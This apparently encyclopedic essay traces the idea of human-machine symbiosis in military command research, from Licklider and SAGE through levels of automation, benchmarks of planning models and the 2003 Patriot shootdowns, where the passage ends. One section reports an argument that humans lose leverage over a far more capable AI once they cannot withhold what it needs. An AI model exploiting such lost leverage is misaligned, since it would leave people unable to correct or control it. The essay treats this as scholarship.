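# Human-machine symbiosis as an idea in military AI research

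## What human-machine symbiosis means in military research

Human-machine symbiosis is the claim that a person and a machine, closely coupled and each adapting to the other, think and decide better than either alone. The idea goes back to J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), and military research sponsors have returned to it ever since. They are mostly interested in desk work, such as reading reports, working out what an enemy is about to do, and comparing plans and choosing one in time to act on it. Computers do some of this work far faster than people and some of it badly, so sponsors hope that the right arrangement will combine the strengths of both.

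### The borrowed biology

Military writers on human-machine symbiosis almost always assume mutualism, in which both partners gain. Licklider's own example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which need each other. Biologists use "symbiosis" more broadly, for any close, long-term association between organisms of different species. This includes commensalism, in which one partner gains and the other is unaffected, as when a remora rides on a shark, and parasitism, in which one gains and the other is harmed.

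Whether they are right to assume it depends on how each partner does with the other compared with how it would do alone. Biologists call doing alone the "no-interaction baseline", as Mohseni (2026) explains in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. For an officer with a planning tool, the baseline is an officer who never had the tool. An officer who has relied on it for a year may not perform at that baseline without it. In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) describe how this could happen. The person asks the machine because that takes less effort than finding out. The machine takes in information about the person and their surroundings, and its answers become more plausible. Meanwhile the person gets worse at finding out, which makes asking easier by comparison, and eventually can't work well without the machine. Hu-Bolz and Stovold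 studied this loop with simulated users, so it is a possibility rather than a finding about officers. A simple check would be to take the machine away. If an officer plans better than the baseline with the tool but worse than the baseline when the enemy jams the link, the relationship is not obviously a mutualism.

It is less clear how a machine, such as planning software, could benefit from symbiosis. Hu-Bolz and Stovold measure the benefit as information. Mohseni treats an AI as if it had goals, based only on its behaviour, and measures the benefit by how far it achieves them. In most military writing, the benefit is a better decision, which helps the officer and the force. Strictly speaking, this is closer to commensalism, in which one partner, here the person, benefits and the other is unaffected.

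The analogy is more useful for understanding dependence. Mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other, and Mohseni argues that the same would happen between people and a far more capable AI. Once people could neither withhold something the AI needs nor seriously harm its interests, they would be better off only if it were sufficiently aligned with them. Mohseni acknowledges that the argument assumes human leverage shrinks as AI improves. The military idea has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the person still adds something.

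### Terms of command

Military research on human-machine symbiosis is set in command and control, the work of directing forces: gathering information, deciding, giving orders and following their effect. Under the US Defense Department's definition, which the US standards agency NIST reproduces in *Command and Control*, a designated commander exercises authority through an arrangement of personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. Software is part of the equipment, and command stays with a person. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, assigns responsibility, authority and accountability to the commander.

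Before a commander decides, a staff works out what the problem is (American doctrine calls this mission analysis) and then proposes plans, usually several, for reaching the military aim. These plans are called courses of action, and language models can already draft them. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), COA-GPT, a system by Goecks and colleagues, takes mission information as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds.

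Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, describe automation as dependent on outside control. They describe autonomy as a higher level of automation, in which the system determines its own operation without human intervention. Many systems fall between the two, and engineers rank them on scales called levels of automation.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains how the Defense Department classifies weapon systems by the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it. For all three categories, department policy requires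 "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This means that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it manually.

These categories concern permission. An officer can be firmly in the loop, selecting every target, and think no better for having the machine there.

### One task, four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a major on a planning staff has until dawn to stop an enemy from moving missile launchers across a river. The three strike plans are to destroy the bridge, hit the fuel depot that supplies the launchers, or hit the launchers where they stand, at the edge of a village. The major has an AI tool that runs on a language model. However the major and the tool divide the work, the commander picks the target, so a human stays in the loop throughout.

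In the simplest arrangement, the software is a tool. The major drafts the three plans and asks the software for flight times, fuel loads and the weather over the river at four in the morning. It answers, then does nothing until the next question.

In what engineers call supervisory control, the major sets the aim and the limits, such as no strike within 500 metres of a house. The software generates plans, ranks them, and re-ranks them as reports come in. The major watches for errors and overrides the ranking when it looks wrong. The major's knowledge is used at the start, to set the limits, and again when something seems wrong.

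In teaming, the human and the software each do part of a shared task. The software tracks air defences and warns, unprompted, that a radar has moved into the path of the depot strike, while the major talks to the legal adviser about the village. What each finds changes what the other does next. But the software would run the same way with a different major.

In symbiosis, the major and the software build the plan through short exchanges, none of which produces a finished plan. The major mentions that friendly forces will need the bridge next week. The software drops the bridge plan and reports that the launchers can move only on a special transporter, of which the enemy has two. The two now work out how to hold the launchers in place for a day, which was not one of the three plans. Over the following months, the software's prompts focus more on what this major tends to overlook, and the major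 learns that the software's estimates of air defences are too optimistic at night. Replacing either of them would lose some of the performance.

### Four claims in one phrase

That last arrangement packs together four claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.

First, people and machines are supposed to have complementary abilities. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from a British and an American defence think tank, says people are better at tasks that depend on context and on creative exploration, while machines are better at tasks that need speed, precision, repetition or very large volumes of data. The claim that their abilities are complementary would be stronger if the major and the software worked separately on the same case and made different mistakes, and weaker if one of them were better at everything or both overlooked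 the same things.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is half of such a test. It gave twenty language models the documents for ten invented crises and asked for a mission analysis of each. Another model then graded the results against 1,257 requirements that planning experts had written. The models met 58% of the requirements whose answer was stated in a single document, 49% of those that drew on several documents, and 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. They met only 31% of the requirements for identifying information a commander still needs before deciding. Most failures were omissions, and outright errors were much rarer. These omissions look like gaps an experienced officer could fill, but the benchmark includes no briefs by human planners, so it cannot show whether officers would catch them or, given the same documents and time, leave out the same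 things.

Close coupling is also supposed to work better than handing tasks back and forth. A test would keep the same major and the same software and vary only the exchange. In one condition, the software would get the whole problem and return finished plans; in the other, the two would work in short turns. If short turns produced better plans in the same time, that would support close coupling. Equal or worse plans would count against it, and they are quite possible, since constant exchanges might interrupt the major's thinking. Existing research on human-AI teams helps less here than one would expect. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) reports on a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 teaming experiments. Nearly half studied a form of handing tasks back and forth, called an "assistant" arrangement, in which one person and one AI do tasks in sequence and the user starts every exchange.

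Another element of symbiosis is mutual adaptation. People adjust to any tool they use for long, so the machine's adaptation is the distinctive part. One could test for it by replacing the major's software with a fresh copy after several months. If the plans got worse, the software had adapted in a way that mattered; if nothing changed, only the major had been learning. Adaptation is not automatically good, however. Hu-Bolz and Stovold point out that as a machine adjusts to its user, its guesses become more convincing to that user, who can check them only against the world itself. Under the Pentagon directive that the Congressional Research Service describes, a weapon whose operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, must go through testing and evaluation again. This rule would apply to a weapon that kept adapting to its operator, but not to the major's planning tool, which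 is not a weapon.

Finally, the pair is supposed to outperform its better member. Licklider claimed only that the partnership would do much better than "man alone", but Kaushal and colleagues claim that interdependent teams can outperform both humans and machines individually. Testing this stronger claim requires measuring the human alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Suppose that over a hundred cases the major alone picks the best plan 60 times, the software alone 75 times, and the two together 70 times. The pair does better than the major, but the force would have done better still by using the software alone. Researchers call the pair's margin over its better member synergy. Here it is minus five cases, whereas a positive margin would support the stronger claim.

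Scoring the plans is harder than the subtraction because strike plans have no answer key. When four qualified planners graded the same sample of items for MA-Bench, their agreement was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A person and a fixed program can together outperform either one alone without adapting to each other, if they have different weaknesses. But complementary abilities can also be wasted. For example, a major who cannot tell which of the software's suggestions to reject will reject some good ones and accept some bad ones.

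### Where symbiosis and teaming overlap

Published definitions seldom keep these claims apart, and they disagree about which of them belong to symbiosis. The survey by Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, is a good place to see this, because it defines ten neighbouring concepts side by side. Teaming is a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. Symbiosis is a "mutually beneficial relationship" that joins human expertise to machine computation. Chen and colleagues then rate the concepts:

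| Concept | Level of collaboration | Machine autonomy | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-machine collaboration | Medium | Medium | Active |
| Human-machine teaming | High | Low to medium | High |
| Human-machine symbiosis | High | Low | High |
| Human-autonomy teaming | High | High | High |

Symbiosis and teaming differ slightly in how much autonomy the machine has. The definition of symbiosis includes complementary abilities but not close coupling or mutual adaptation, so software that works the same way for every user would qualify.

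Kaushal and colleagues instead treat adaptation as part of teaming. They define teaming as a process with a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both human and machine, and they contrast it with artillery, whose effects an operator can predict. In their example, an operator's rules of engagement limit what a drone does, and the drone's classification of targets changes what the operator decides. This mutual change is weak, because the drone can follow its rules without learning anything about the operator. Kaushal and colleagues use "teaming" mainly for physical tasks and "collaboration" for cognitive ones such as decision-making. By their usage, the major choosing among strike plans is collaborating, which Chen and colleagues rank below teaming.

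Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, finds the literature "critically inconsistent" on these words and distinguishes augmentation, in which AI is a tool under human control, from symbiosis, in which AI is a partner and each side adapts to the other. Tong also expects designers who believe they are building a symbiotic system to favour more autonomy for the AI, whereas Chen and colleagues assign less autonomy to symbiosis than to any kind of teaming. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, describes "symbiotic cognition", in which a human and an AI form a coupled unit, constrain each other, and do complementary work.

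Definitions of teaming also have problems. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) quotes one that requires team members with "unique and complementary capabilities", and questions how that would distinguish an AI teammate from a tool. A pocket calculator, for example, has capabilities that complement its owner's. Studies of teaming also differ in how many people they involve. An audit of this research, *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), classified 27 records as one person with one AI and 23 as groups of human peers working with an AI. Evidence from one doctor reading scans with an AI does not show how doctors and nurses coordinate around one, and the same limit applies to military staffs, which also work in groups.

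Mutual adaptation is the most workable way to distinguish symbiosis from teaming, the current defence term. Teaming covers people and AI or robots working on a shared task, whether or not either side adapts, while symbiosis requires both to adapt.

Symbiosis is also a research framing, a shared description of a problem that guides what sponsors fund, what engineers build and what evaluators measure, so the choice of word has practical effects. Tong argues that a team that thinks it is building an augmented system will prioritize human control and explainability, while one that thinks it is building a symbiotic system may prioritize mutual adaptation and fluent conversation. In the major's case, a sponsor who sees a supervision problem funds alarms and override controls, and measures how quickly the major catches the software's errors. If the sponsor sees a symbiosis instead, the money goes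 to software that models the major, and the evaluation measures the plan the two produce together. Both projects could report success with the same major and the same strike plans. No single experiment would show either sponsor to be wrong, because a framing is a choice about what to study. The shared description also contains claims that can be shown to be false, but only if someone runs the comparison each claim needs.

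## Air defence and Licklider's man-computer symbiosis, 1951–1968

Licklider, an experimental psychologist who studied hearing, came to computers through air defence. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American radar was unlikely to detect bombers flying low over the Arctic. The US Air Force turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1951, 28 scientists spent six months on a study called Project Charles and endorsed a plan to send readings from many radars to a fast digital computer, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of the study, recounts in its history. Licklider was the only psychologist among them, according to the biographical entry *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett*.

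### The operators of SAGE

This work produced the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to a direction centre, where a computer combined them into one picture, tracked the aircraft and worked out where to send interceptors. The first centre began operating in July 1958 and the last in 1963. The Computer History Museum (2017) puts the total cost at $8 billion in 1964 dollars.

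More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre, most of them at consoles wired to the computer. *Sage*, a 1957 paper by three of the system's engineers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, describes what these operators saw and did. The main screen, 19 inches across, showed aircraft tracks on a map, and the computer updated the displays every two and a half seconds. By pressing keys, an operator could choose what to see, give the computer an instruction or request a special display, which appeared within seconds. A smaller screen could show why the computer had rejected the operator's last action. Operators also pointed a light gun at an aircraft on the screen to give it an identification number, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains.

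Everett and colleagues justified using human operators by what people did better than the computer. Operators could pass information to other bases by telephone, recognised certain patterns faster and, most importantly, made the tactical judgments, such as who an aircraft belonged to and which weapons to commit. Trials of a prototype around Cape Cod suggest that the combination worked, within limits. In eight tests between November 1955 and January 1956, 50 aircraft attacked Boston, and 24 of the 62 interceptors sent up succeeded. By 1957, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, almost every interception succeeded as long as there were no more than the system could direct. These results are for operators, computer and pilots together, so they don't show how much the operators' judgment added.

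Licklider worked on the operators' displays. With an engineer, Herbert Weiss, he set up a group at Lincoln Laboratory that was half psychologists and half electrical engineers. He says in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988) that the group wanted the screen to show an aircraft's track instead of separate radar blips, with colour marking the most recent part, so that an operator could tell which way the aircraft was going.

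Another Lincoln machine, the TX-2, turned Licklider towards computing. It was an experimental computer that one person could use directly, and its designer, Wesley Clark, suggested that Licklider spend a couple of hours a day on it. In 1957 he left MIT for a consulting firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, mainly to have a digital computer to work with. The first one disappointed him because it took two and a half days to solve a model that an analog computer had solved 30 times a second while he turned the knobs and watched the result change. Its successor, the PDP-1, was much better, and he was soon spending four or five hours a day at a console.

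Licklider knew two ways of working with a computer in real time. SAGE operators shared one machine, but only to carry out a single air-defence procedure that programmers had fixed in advance. A TX-2 user could try anything, but only one person could use the machine at a time. *Extending Interactivity*, a history of time-sharing, describes his 1957 proposal to the Air Force to combine the two, *The Truly SAGE System, or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking*. He envisaged a network of centres, each with a large computer that many scientists and engineers could use at the same time for whatever problems they had.

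### The argument of *Man-Computer Symbiosis*

Licklider's 1960 paper opens with the fig tree and its pollinator, a small wasp whose larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary. Licklider wrote that no person and computer yet depended on each other like this, and he distinguished man-computer symbiosis from two kinds of system that already existed.

In the "mechanically extended man", a term from J. D. North of the aircraft maker Boulton Paul, the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success. The machine merely extends the arm or the eye, so the arrangement contains only one organism. Automation had since reversed this in some large control systems, where operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider called such systems "semi-automatic", the word in SAGE's name, and had made the same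 complaint directly about SAGE in a 1958 report to the Air Force.

Licklider described SAGE's operators as doing the jobs that the computer couldn't, while Everett and colleagues described them as doing what people do better. Both descriptions can be true, since a person is better than the computer at a job the computer can't do. The disagreement is about where to start. SAGE's engineers automated what they could and gave people the rest, whereas Licklider wanted to start from a person's thinking and add a computer to it. But SAGE's computers already suggested courses of action, and he used this as evidence that a person and a computer might one day contribute to a decision so jointly that nobody could say who had contributed what.

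One of Licklider's two aims was to use the computer before anyone had properly formulated the problem. Computers in 1960 followed procedures that a programmer had worked out in full, and an unforeseen case halted the process. Licklider wanted a computer that could work with a person by trial and error and expose flaws in the person's reasoning.

Licklider's other aim was to use computers for decisions that can't wait. His example was a commander directing a battle with the computers of the day. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. The result is a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggests a tactic to try in simulation. By then the battle is long over. Almost none of the delay is calculation, so a faster processor would make little difference.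 The commander needs a quick way to ask a question, look at the answer and ask another.

### The log of his own working time

Licklider also needed to show that faster exchanges would improve thinking. He could find no time-and-motion study of technical work, so he kept a log of his own work in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. In one case, he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, no two of which had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the data to a comparable form, then found the answer in a few seconds.

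Licklider told Aspray and Norberg about a similar case. A student, Jerry Elkind, had a stack of graphs from an experiment on manual tracking, and neither he nor Licklider could see what the data meant. They marked every data point with a heavy blob and laid a hundred or so sheets on the floor of a university building. The pattern was obvious when they looked down from a mezzanine.

The log is weak evidence, as Licklider knew. It covers one person, who chose what counted as preparation, and he remarked that his main activity turned out to be keeping records. If preparation did take 85 percent of the time, a machine that did all of it instantly would cut a hundred hours of work to fifteen, making the person nearly seven times as fast. A machine that only halved the preparation would cut the work to 57.5 hours, making the person about 1.7 times as fast. In 1988 Licklider recalled expecting computers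 to double or triple productivity, or multiply it by "four or ten". Ten is more than his own figure allows for the same work. But he had noticed that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable, so some of the gain might have come from attempting better problems.

In logging his hours, Licklider also assumed that preparation could be separated from thinking. This was true in the cases he described, where the answer was plain once the graphs were ready. But someone who plots data by hand may also notice an odd point that a finished chart would hide, and a log of hours wouldn't show that.

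### Who does what

Under Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, decide what counts as a good answer and judge the results. They also deal with events so improbable that nobody has programmed for them. He pointed out that the combined probability of such events is often too high to ignore. The computer turns hypotheses into models and tests them against data, runs simulations, plots graphs and does the clerical work between decisions. It also makes simple evaluations of courses of action where a formal statistical analysis is possible.

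Licklider based his case for symbiosis on a comparison of human and computer abilities, much like the list that the psychologist Paul Fitts had drawn up in 1951. He described people as flexible and able to do many things in parallel, but slow and error-prone. Computers were fast and accurate, but they did only one or a few simple operations at a time and couldn't depart from their programs.

None of this was possible with the equipment of 1960, and Licklider went through five things that would have to change:

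- **Sharing the computer.** A large computer was too fast and too expensive for one person to think with, so it would have to divide its time among many users. He imagined "thinking centers" in 10 or 15 years that would also do the work of libraries, with wide-band lines connecting them to one another and leased lines connecting them to their users.
- **Memory hardware.** Storing even part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at 1960 prices, billions of dollars. He expected computers to hold figures and references, and books to hold the rest.
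- **Memory organisation.** People look things up by half-remembered names and patterns. Edward Fredkin's "trie" stored entries letter by letter, so that entries with the same opening letters shared space. Someone who looked in vain for "Egan, J. P." would be a step or two away from "Egan, James".
- **Language.** We give people goals and give computers steps. Licklider saw two ways round this: programs that find their own steps towards a goal, and ready-made routines that the user can call up by name and string together.
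- **Displays and controls.** He wanted a desk surface on which the person and the computer could both draw and write, a wall display for teams, and speech.

The military user matters most in Licklider's passage on displays and controls. He thought a company president could wait for a briefing, but a commander might have ten minutes to make a critical decision, and nobody would take a commander away from work to learn typing. He was therefore interested in communicating with computers by speech. He estimated that a truly symbiotic exchange would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, and that practically significant speech recognition was perhaps five years away. He also reported laboratory experiments in which teams did better when they coordinated informally around one large display than when each operator sat at a separate console, as in SAGE, and the computer did the coordinating.

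Of the four claims that "symbiosis" now combines, "Man-Computer Symbiosis" makes two strongly: that the partners have complementary abilities and that they are closely coupled. On the third, that the partnership outperforms its better member, Licklider goes slightly beyond comparing it with "man alone", since he also hopes in the introduction that it will process data better than any existing machine. He says little about the fourth, mutual adaptation. The person does most of the adapting, by learning to print letters that the computer can read and to use its programming languages. On the computer's adaptation, he only briefly mentions early programs that might one day improve their own procedures. In 1988 he described a more mutual goal from his later years in government, a system that would improve the computer by reorganising it and improve the user by letting them learn along the way.

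### Equal partners?

Licklider proposed an unequal partnership. The person decides what the work is for and whether it has succeeded, while the computer does the "routinizable" part. Even in diagnosis and pattern matching, where he expected the computer to help, it would have "a clearly secondary status". Readers often take the partnership to be equal, and his comparisons of the computer to a colleague and to "another engineer" invite that reading.

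Licklider did not describe people and machines as equals at any stage. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he thought the imbalance would eventually reverse, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". Symbiosis was for the period before then. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. Counting from 1960, Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

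Licklider probably had some part in the estimate. In November 1958 he presented part of an Air Force study's findings for its committee on the roles of men in future systems, and the passage about machines doing militarily significant thinking matches the estimate almost word for word. The forecast was, if anything, too early, since machines alone did little of that kind of thinking in 1980. The five years allowed for developing symbiosis were also too few, because although people could share a computer by 1965, no commander could hold a conversation with one.

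Not all of Licklider's colleagues shared his interest in the interval before computers could solve problems by themselves. As he recalled to Aspray and Norberg, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of artificial intelligence, tended to see interactive computing as a convenient way to write AI programs. Ivan Sutherland, whom Licklider later chose as his successor in government, argued that a system for helping mathematicians prove theorems would be useless once a computer could prove them by itself. Licklider could have accepted that and still wanted the system, as long as it would be useful for long enough to repay the cost of building it.

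### Why a command-and-control office paid for time-sharing

In 1961 the Air Force had a surplus SAGE computer and a software contractor, System Development Corporation (SDC), that was running out of SAGE work. According to *Extending Interactivity*, the Defense Department gave both to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) as a research task in command and control, with $6 million for SDC. Licklider remembered the contract as $7 million or $9 million, in a total budget of about $14 million.

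ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, wanted someone to run this work along with a new programme in behavioural science. Licklider told Ruina and Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon research official, that the problems of command and control were really problems of how people and computers interact. He argued that nobody could direct a battle if they had to stop and write a program in the middle of it. He had used the same example in his 1960 paper, and this time it persuaded them to fund the work. He started in October 1962 and renamed the office the Information Processing Techniques Office. At first his superiors thought he was running a command-and-control office, but he said "interactive computing" at every opportunity until they said it too. This was an early and unusually deliberate use of framing to change what research the same money funded.

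Most of Licklider's funding went to time-sharing, in which a computer serves many users in rapid turn, so that each seems to have it alone. He had SDC convert its SAGE machine to time-sharing from batch processing, where users hand in a job and wait for the printout. He also funded large projects at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley. He argued that researchers couldn't study interaction between people and computers until they had computers to interact with. Few laboratories could afford one per person.

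Clark, who had designed the machine that converted Licklider, argued at MIT that time-sharing would sacrifice video displays and real-time response. This was a serious objection for command and control. SAGE operators had map displays in 1958, while the early users of MIT's system typed at modified typewriters that printed on paper. *Licklider, Joseph Carl Robnett* likewise points out that early time-sharing could not support the graphics that command and control needed. Licklider had also come to think that interaction between many people and a computer mattered more than interaction between one person and a computer, as he told a NATO symposium in 1963.

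Time-sharing did well on that point. Users of MIT's system could share files, and from 1965 they could send each other messages. MIT's next system, Multics, had 408 registered users by June 1970, and two of its programmers went on to create Unix. In 1969 the office began linking its contractors' computers in the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

The military results are harder to find. SDC did build something close to the desk surface that Licklider had imagined in 1960. A user could write proofreading marks on it with a light pen, and the computer would correct the text. But the projector was so weak that the lights had to be off, and then the user couldn't read the book. Sutherland had a console in his Pentagon office that generals and admirals came to try. He eventually moved it to a room with space for one person, because an admiral was afraid to touch the keys while junior officers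 watched. Licklider said in 1988 that he had felt little pressure to make a military case for anything. He was proudest of the people he had picked, and said that two years had been too short to finish anything he could call his own.

### Engelbart's alternative

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was working on a rival idea at the same time, also with Air Force money. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the institute jointly funded his study, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*. His report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, came out in October 1962. He used "augmentation" to mean making a person better able to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purposes, and solve it.

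Engelbart started by asking how people are already as effective as they are. People take in information through limited senses and act on the world through limited movements. In between, they rely on tools, concepts and methods that they did not invent and had to learn. He treated a person, together with language, artefacts, methods and training, as one system, in which a computer is one more artefact. To show how much an artefact matters, he tied a brick to a pencil and tried to write with it. He suggested that if our ancestors had had only pencils like that, they would have written far less, and our ways of thinking might have developed differently.

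Licklider divides work between a human and a computer with different abilities, whereas Engelbart describes one person living and working inside a system. In that system, a better computer changes what the other parts should be. An officer who can rearrange a plan in seconds may start drafting plans differently, and the staff may then need different training and meetings. Engelbart does not treat the computer as a partner, so he avoids the question of what it gains from the relationship. He also takes the human half of mutual adaptation much more seriously than Licklider does in his paper.

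Engelbart's idea is difficult to test. An experiment that gives officers a new computer and changes nothing else would miss most of the benefit he expected, while one that changes the computer, the training and the methods together could reveal a large benefit but not which change produced it.

Licklider admired Engelbart's work and funded it from ARPA. Engelbart had wanted a computer on the premises, but Licklider asked him to connect a display to SDC's time-sharing machine in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away. Engelbart later described the first year as very unproductive. In December 1968 he demonstrated a working system in San Francisco, with a mouse, linked documents and a screen that two people in different cities could work on together. It ran on an SDS 940, a commercial computer whose time-sharing software came from the project Licklider had funded at Berkeley.

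## Older models: dividing the work between operator and machine, 1951–2012

Most engineers who built control systems in the second half of the twentieth century had a narrower aim than Licklider or Engelbart. In their approach, called human-automation integration, they decided which tasks the machine should perform, which the operator should keep, and how the operator should supervise the machine. Writers on symbiosis usually define their idea against this tradition, and they often describe it as cruder than it was.

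### What people and machines each do better

The tradition began with air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board paid for a research plan on the subject, and ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University spent the summer visiting control centres, interviewing staff and writing it. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described four systems that engineers might build. In the first, machines would do everything. In the second, machines would do everything while people watched, ready to take over. In the third, people would perform only certain critical functions, such as planning, and leave the rest to machines. In the fourth, people would stay in charge, as they were in 1950, but with better displays and computers.

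To help choose, they compared people with the machines of the day:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
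| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a general principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers turned this into a design rule that each task should go to the operator or the machine, whichever does it better. This rule is the simplest form of function allocation. The list got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

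Fitts and colleagues were more careful than the rule suggests. They admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion, and that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They also expected cost, training and the loss of unused skills to affect the choice between operator and machine. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list" (de Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*).

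In the same chapter, Fitts and colleagues warned against having a person just watch while machines do routine work, even if the machines do it reliably. Designers quoted this warning much less often. Fitts and colleagues thought monitoring was one of the worst jobs to give someone who has to stay alert. People with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. A controller also can't take over sensibly in an emergency without knowing where the aircraft are and what they were doing a short time before.

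The report proposed that "machines should monitor humans", rather than the reverse. Railways already worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. In air traffic control, the equipment would prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, warned in the foreword that readers might dispute this proposal.

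### Ten levels and a supervisor

Fitts's list assigns each task to either the person or the machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT needed finer distinctions for undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A Naval Ocean Systems Center report on one such arm records that the US Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work.

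A deep-diving vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. Three kilometres down, a command takes two seconds to arrive and the result takes another two to come back, so someone steering an arm by joystick would wait four seconds to see the effect of each movement. But nobody in the 1970s could build a robot that would do one-off jobs alone.

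Supervisory control was a compromise in which the operator sets a goal, such as closing a valve, and a computer on the vehicle moves the arm using its own sensors. The operator watches the computer's reports and steps in when something goes wrong. In Sheridan's later account, the supervisor plans the work, teaches the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result.

Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible arrangements on a scale of ten levels. Engineers usually cite the version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*:

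1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out that option if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the option, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
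9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The scale ranks several things at once. Between levels 2 and 4 the person sees fewer options, between 5 and 7 they lose the chance to stop the action, and above 7 they learn less about what the computer did. If the operator is distracted, a weapon at level 5 does not fire, but one at level 6 does. Pentagon policy draws roughly the same line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

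### One engagement in four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues divided a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They gave each stage its own level of automation because a single number can't describe a system that automates one part of a job heavily and another hardly at all.

Suppose an air defence battery's radar picks up a fast, descending object. To acquire information, the computer aims the radar, tracks the object and sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. At a low level of automation, the operator would aim the radar and choose what to query.

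In the analysis stage, the computer identifies the tracked object by comparing its speed, height and angle of descent with stored profiles, then displays the symbol for an incoming missile. At a low level of automation, it would show the measurements and leave the operator to interpret them.

The decision is whether to fire. The computer might recommend firing and wait for the operator to press a button (level 5), or start a countdown that the operator can stop (level 6). Carrying out the decision means launching an interceptor and guiding it to the target, which happens too fast for anyone to do by hand.

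This battery would score high at every stage except the choice of action, where it would score 5. Arguments about keeping a human in the loop are mostly about that stage. But an operator who sees only the symbol for an incoming missile has little other information to judge by, so the computer's analysis has largely determined the decision by the time the computer requests approval.

Parasuraman and colleagues asked designers to judge each level of automation first by its effects on the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a mistake. An experiment by Endsley and Kaber (1999), reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, shows why these questions matter. Thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times.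 While it worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. But people recovered worse from failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them, a problem that designers would miss if they tested only normal operation.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found about the Tornado.

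The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and had just begun its descent, at just under 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They queried it and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

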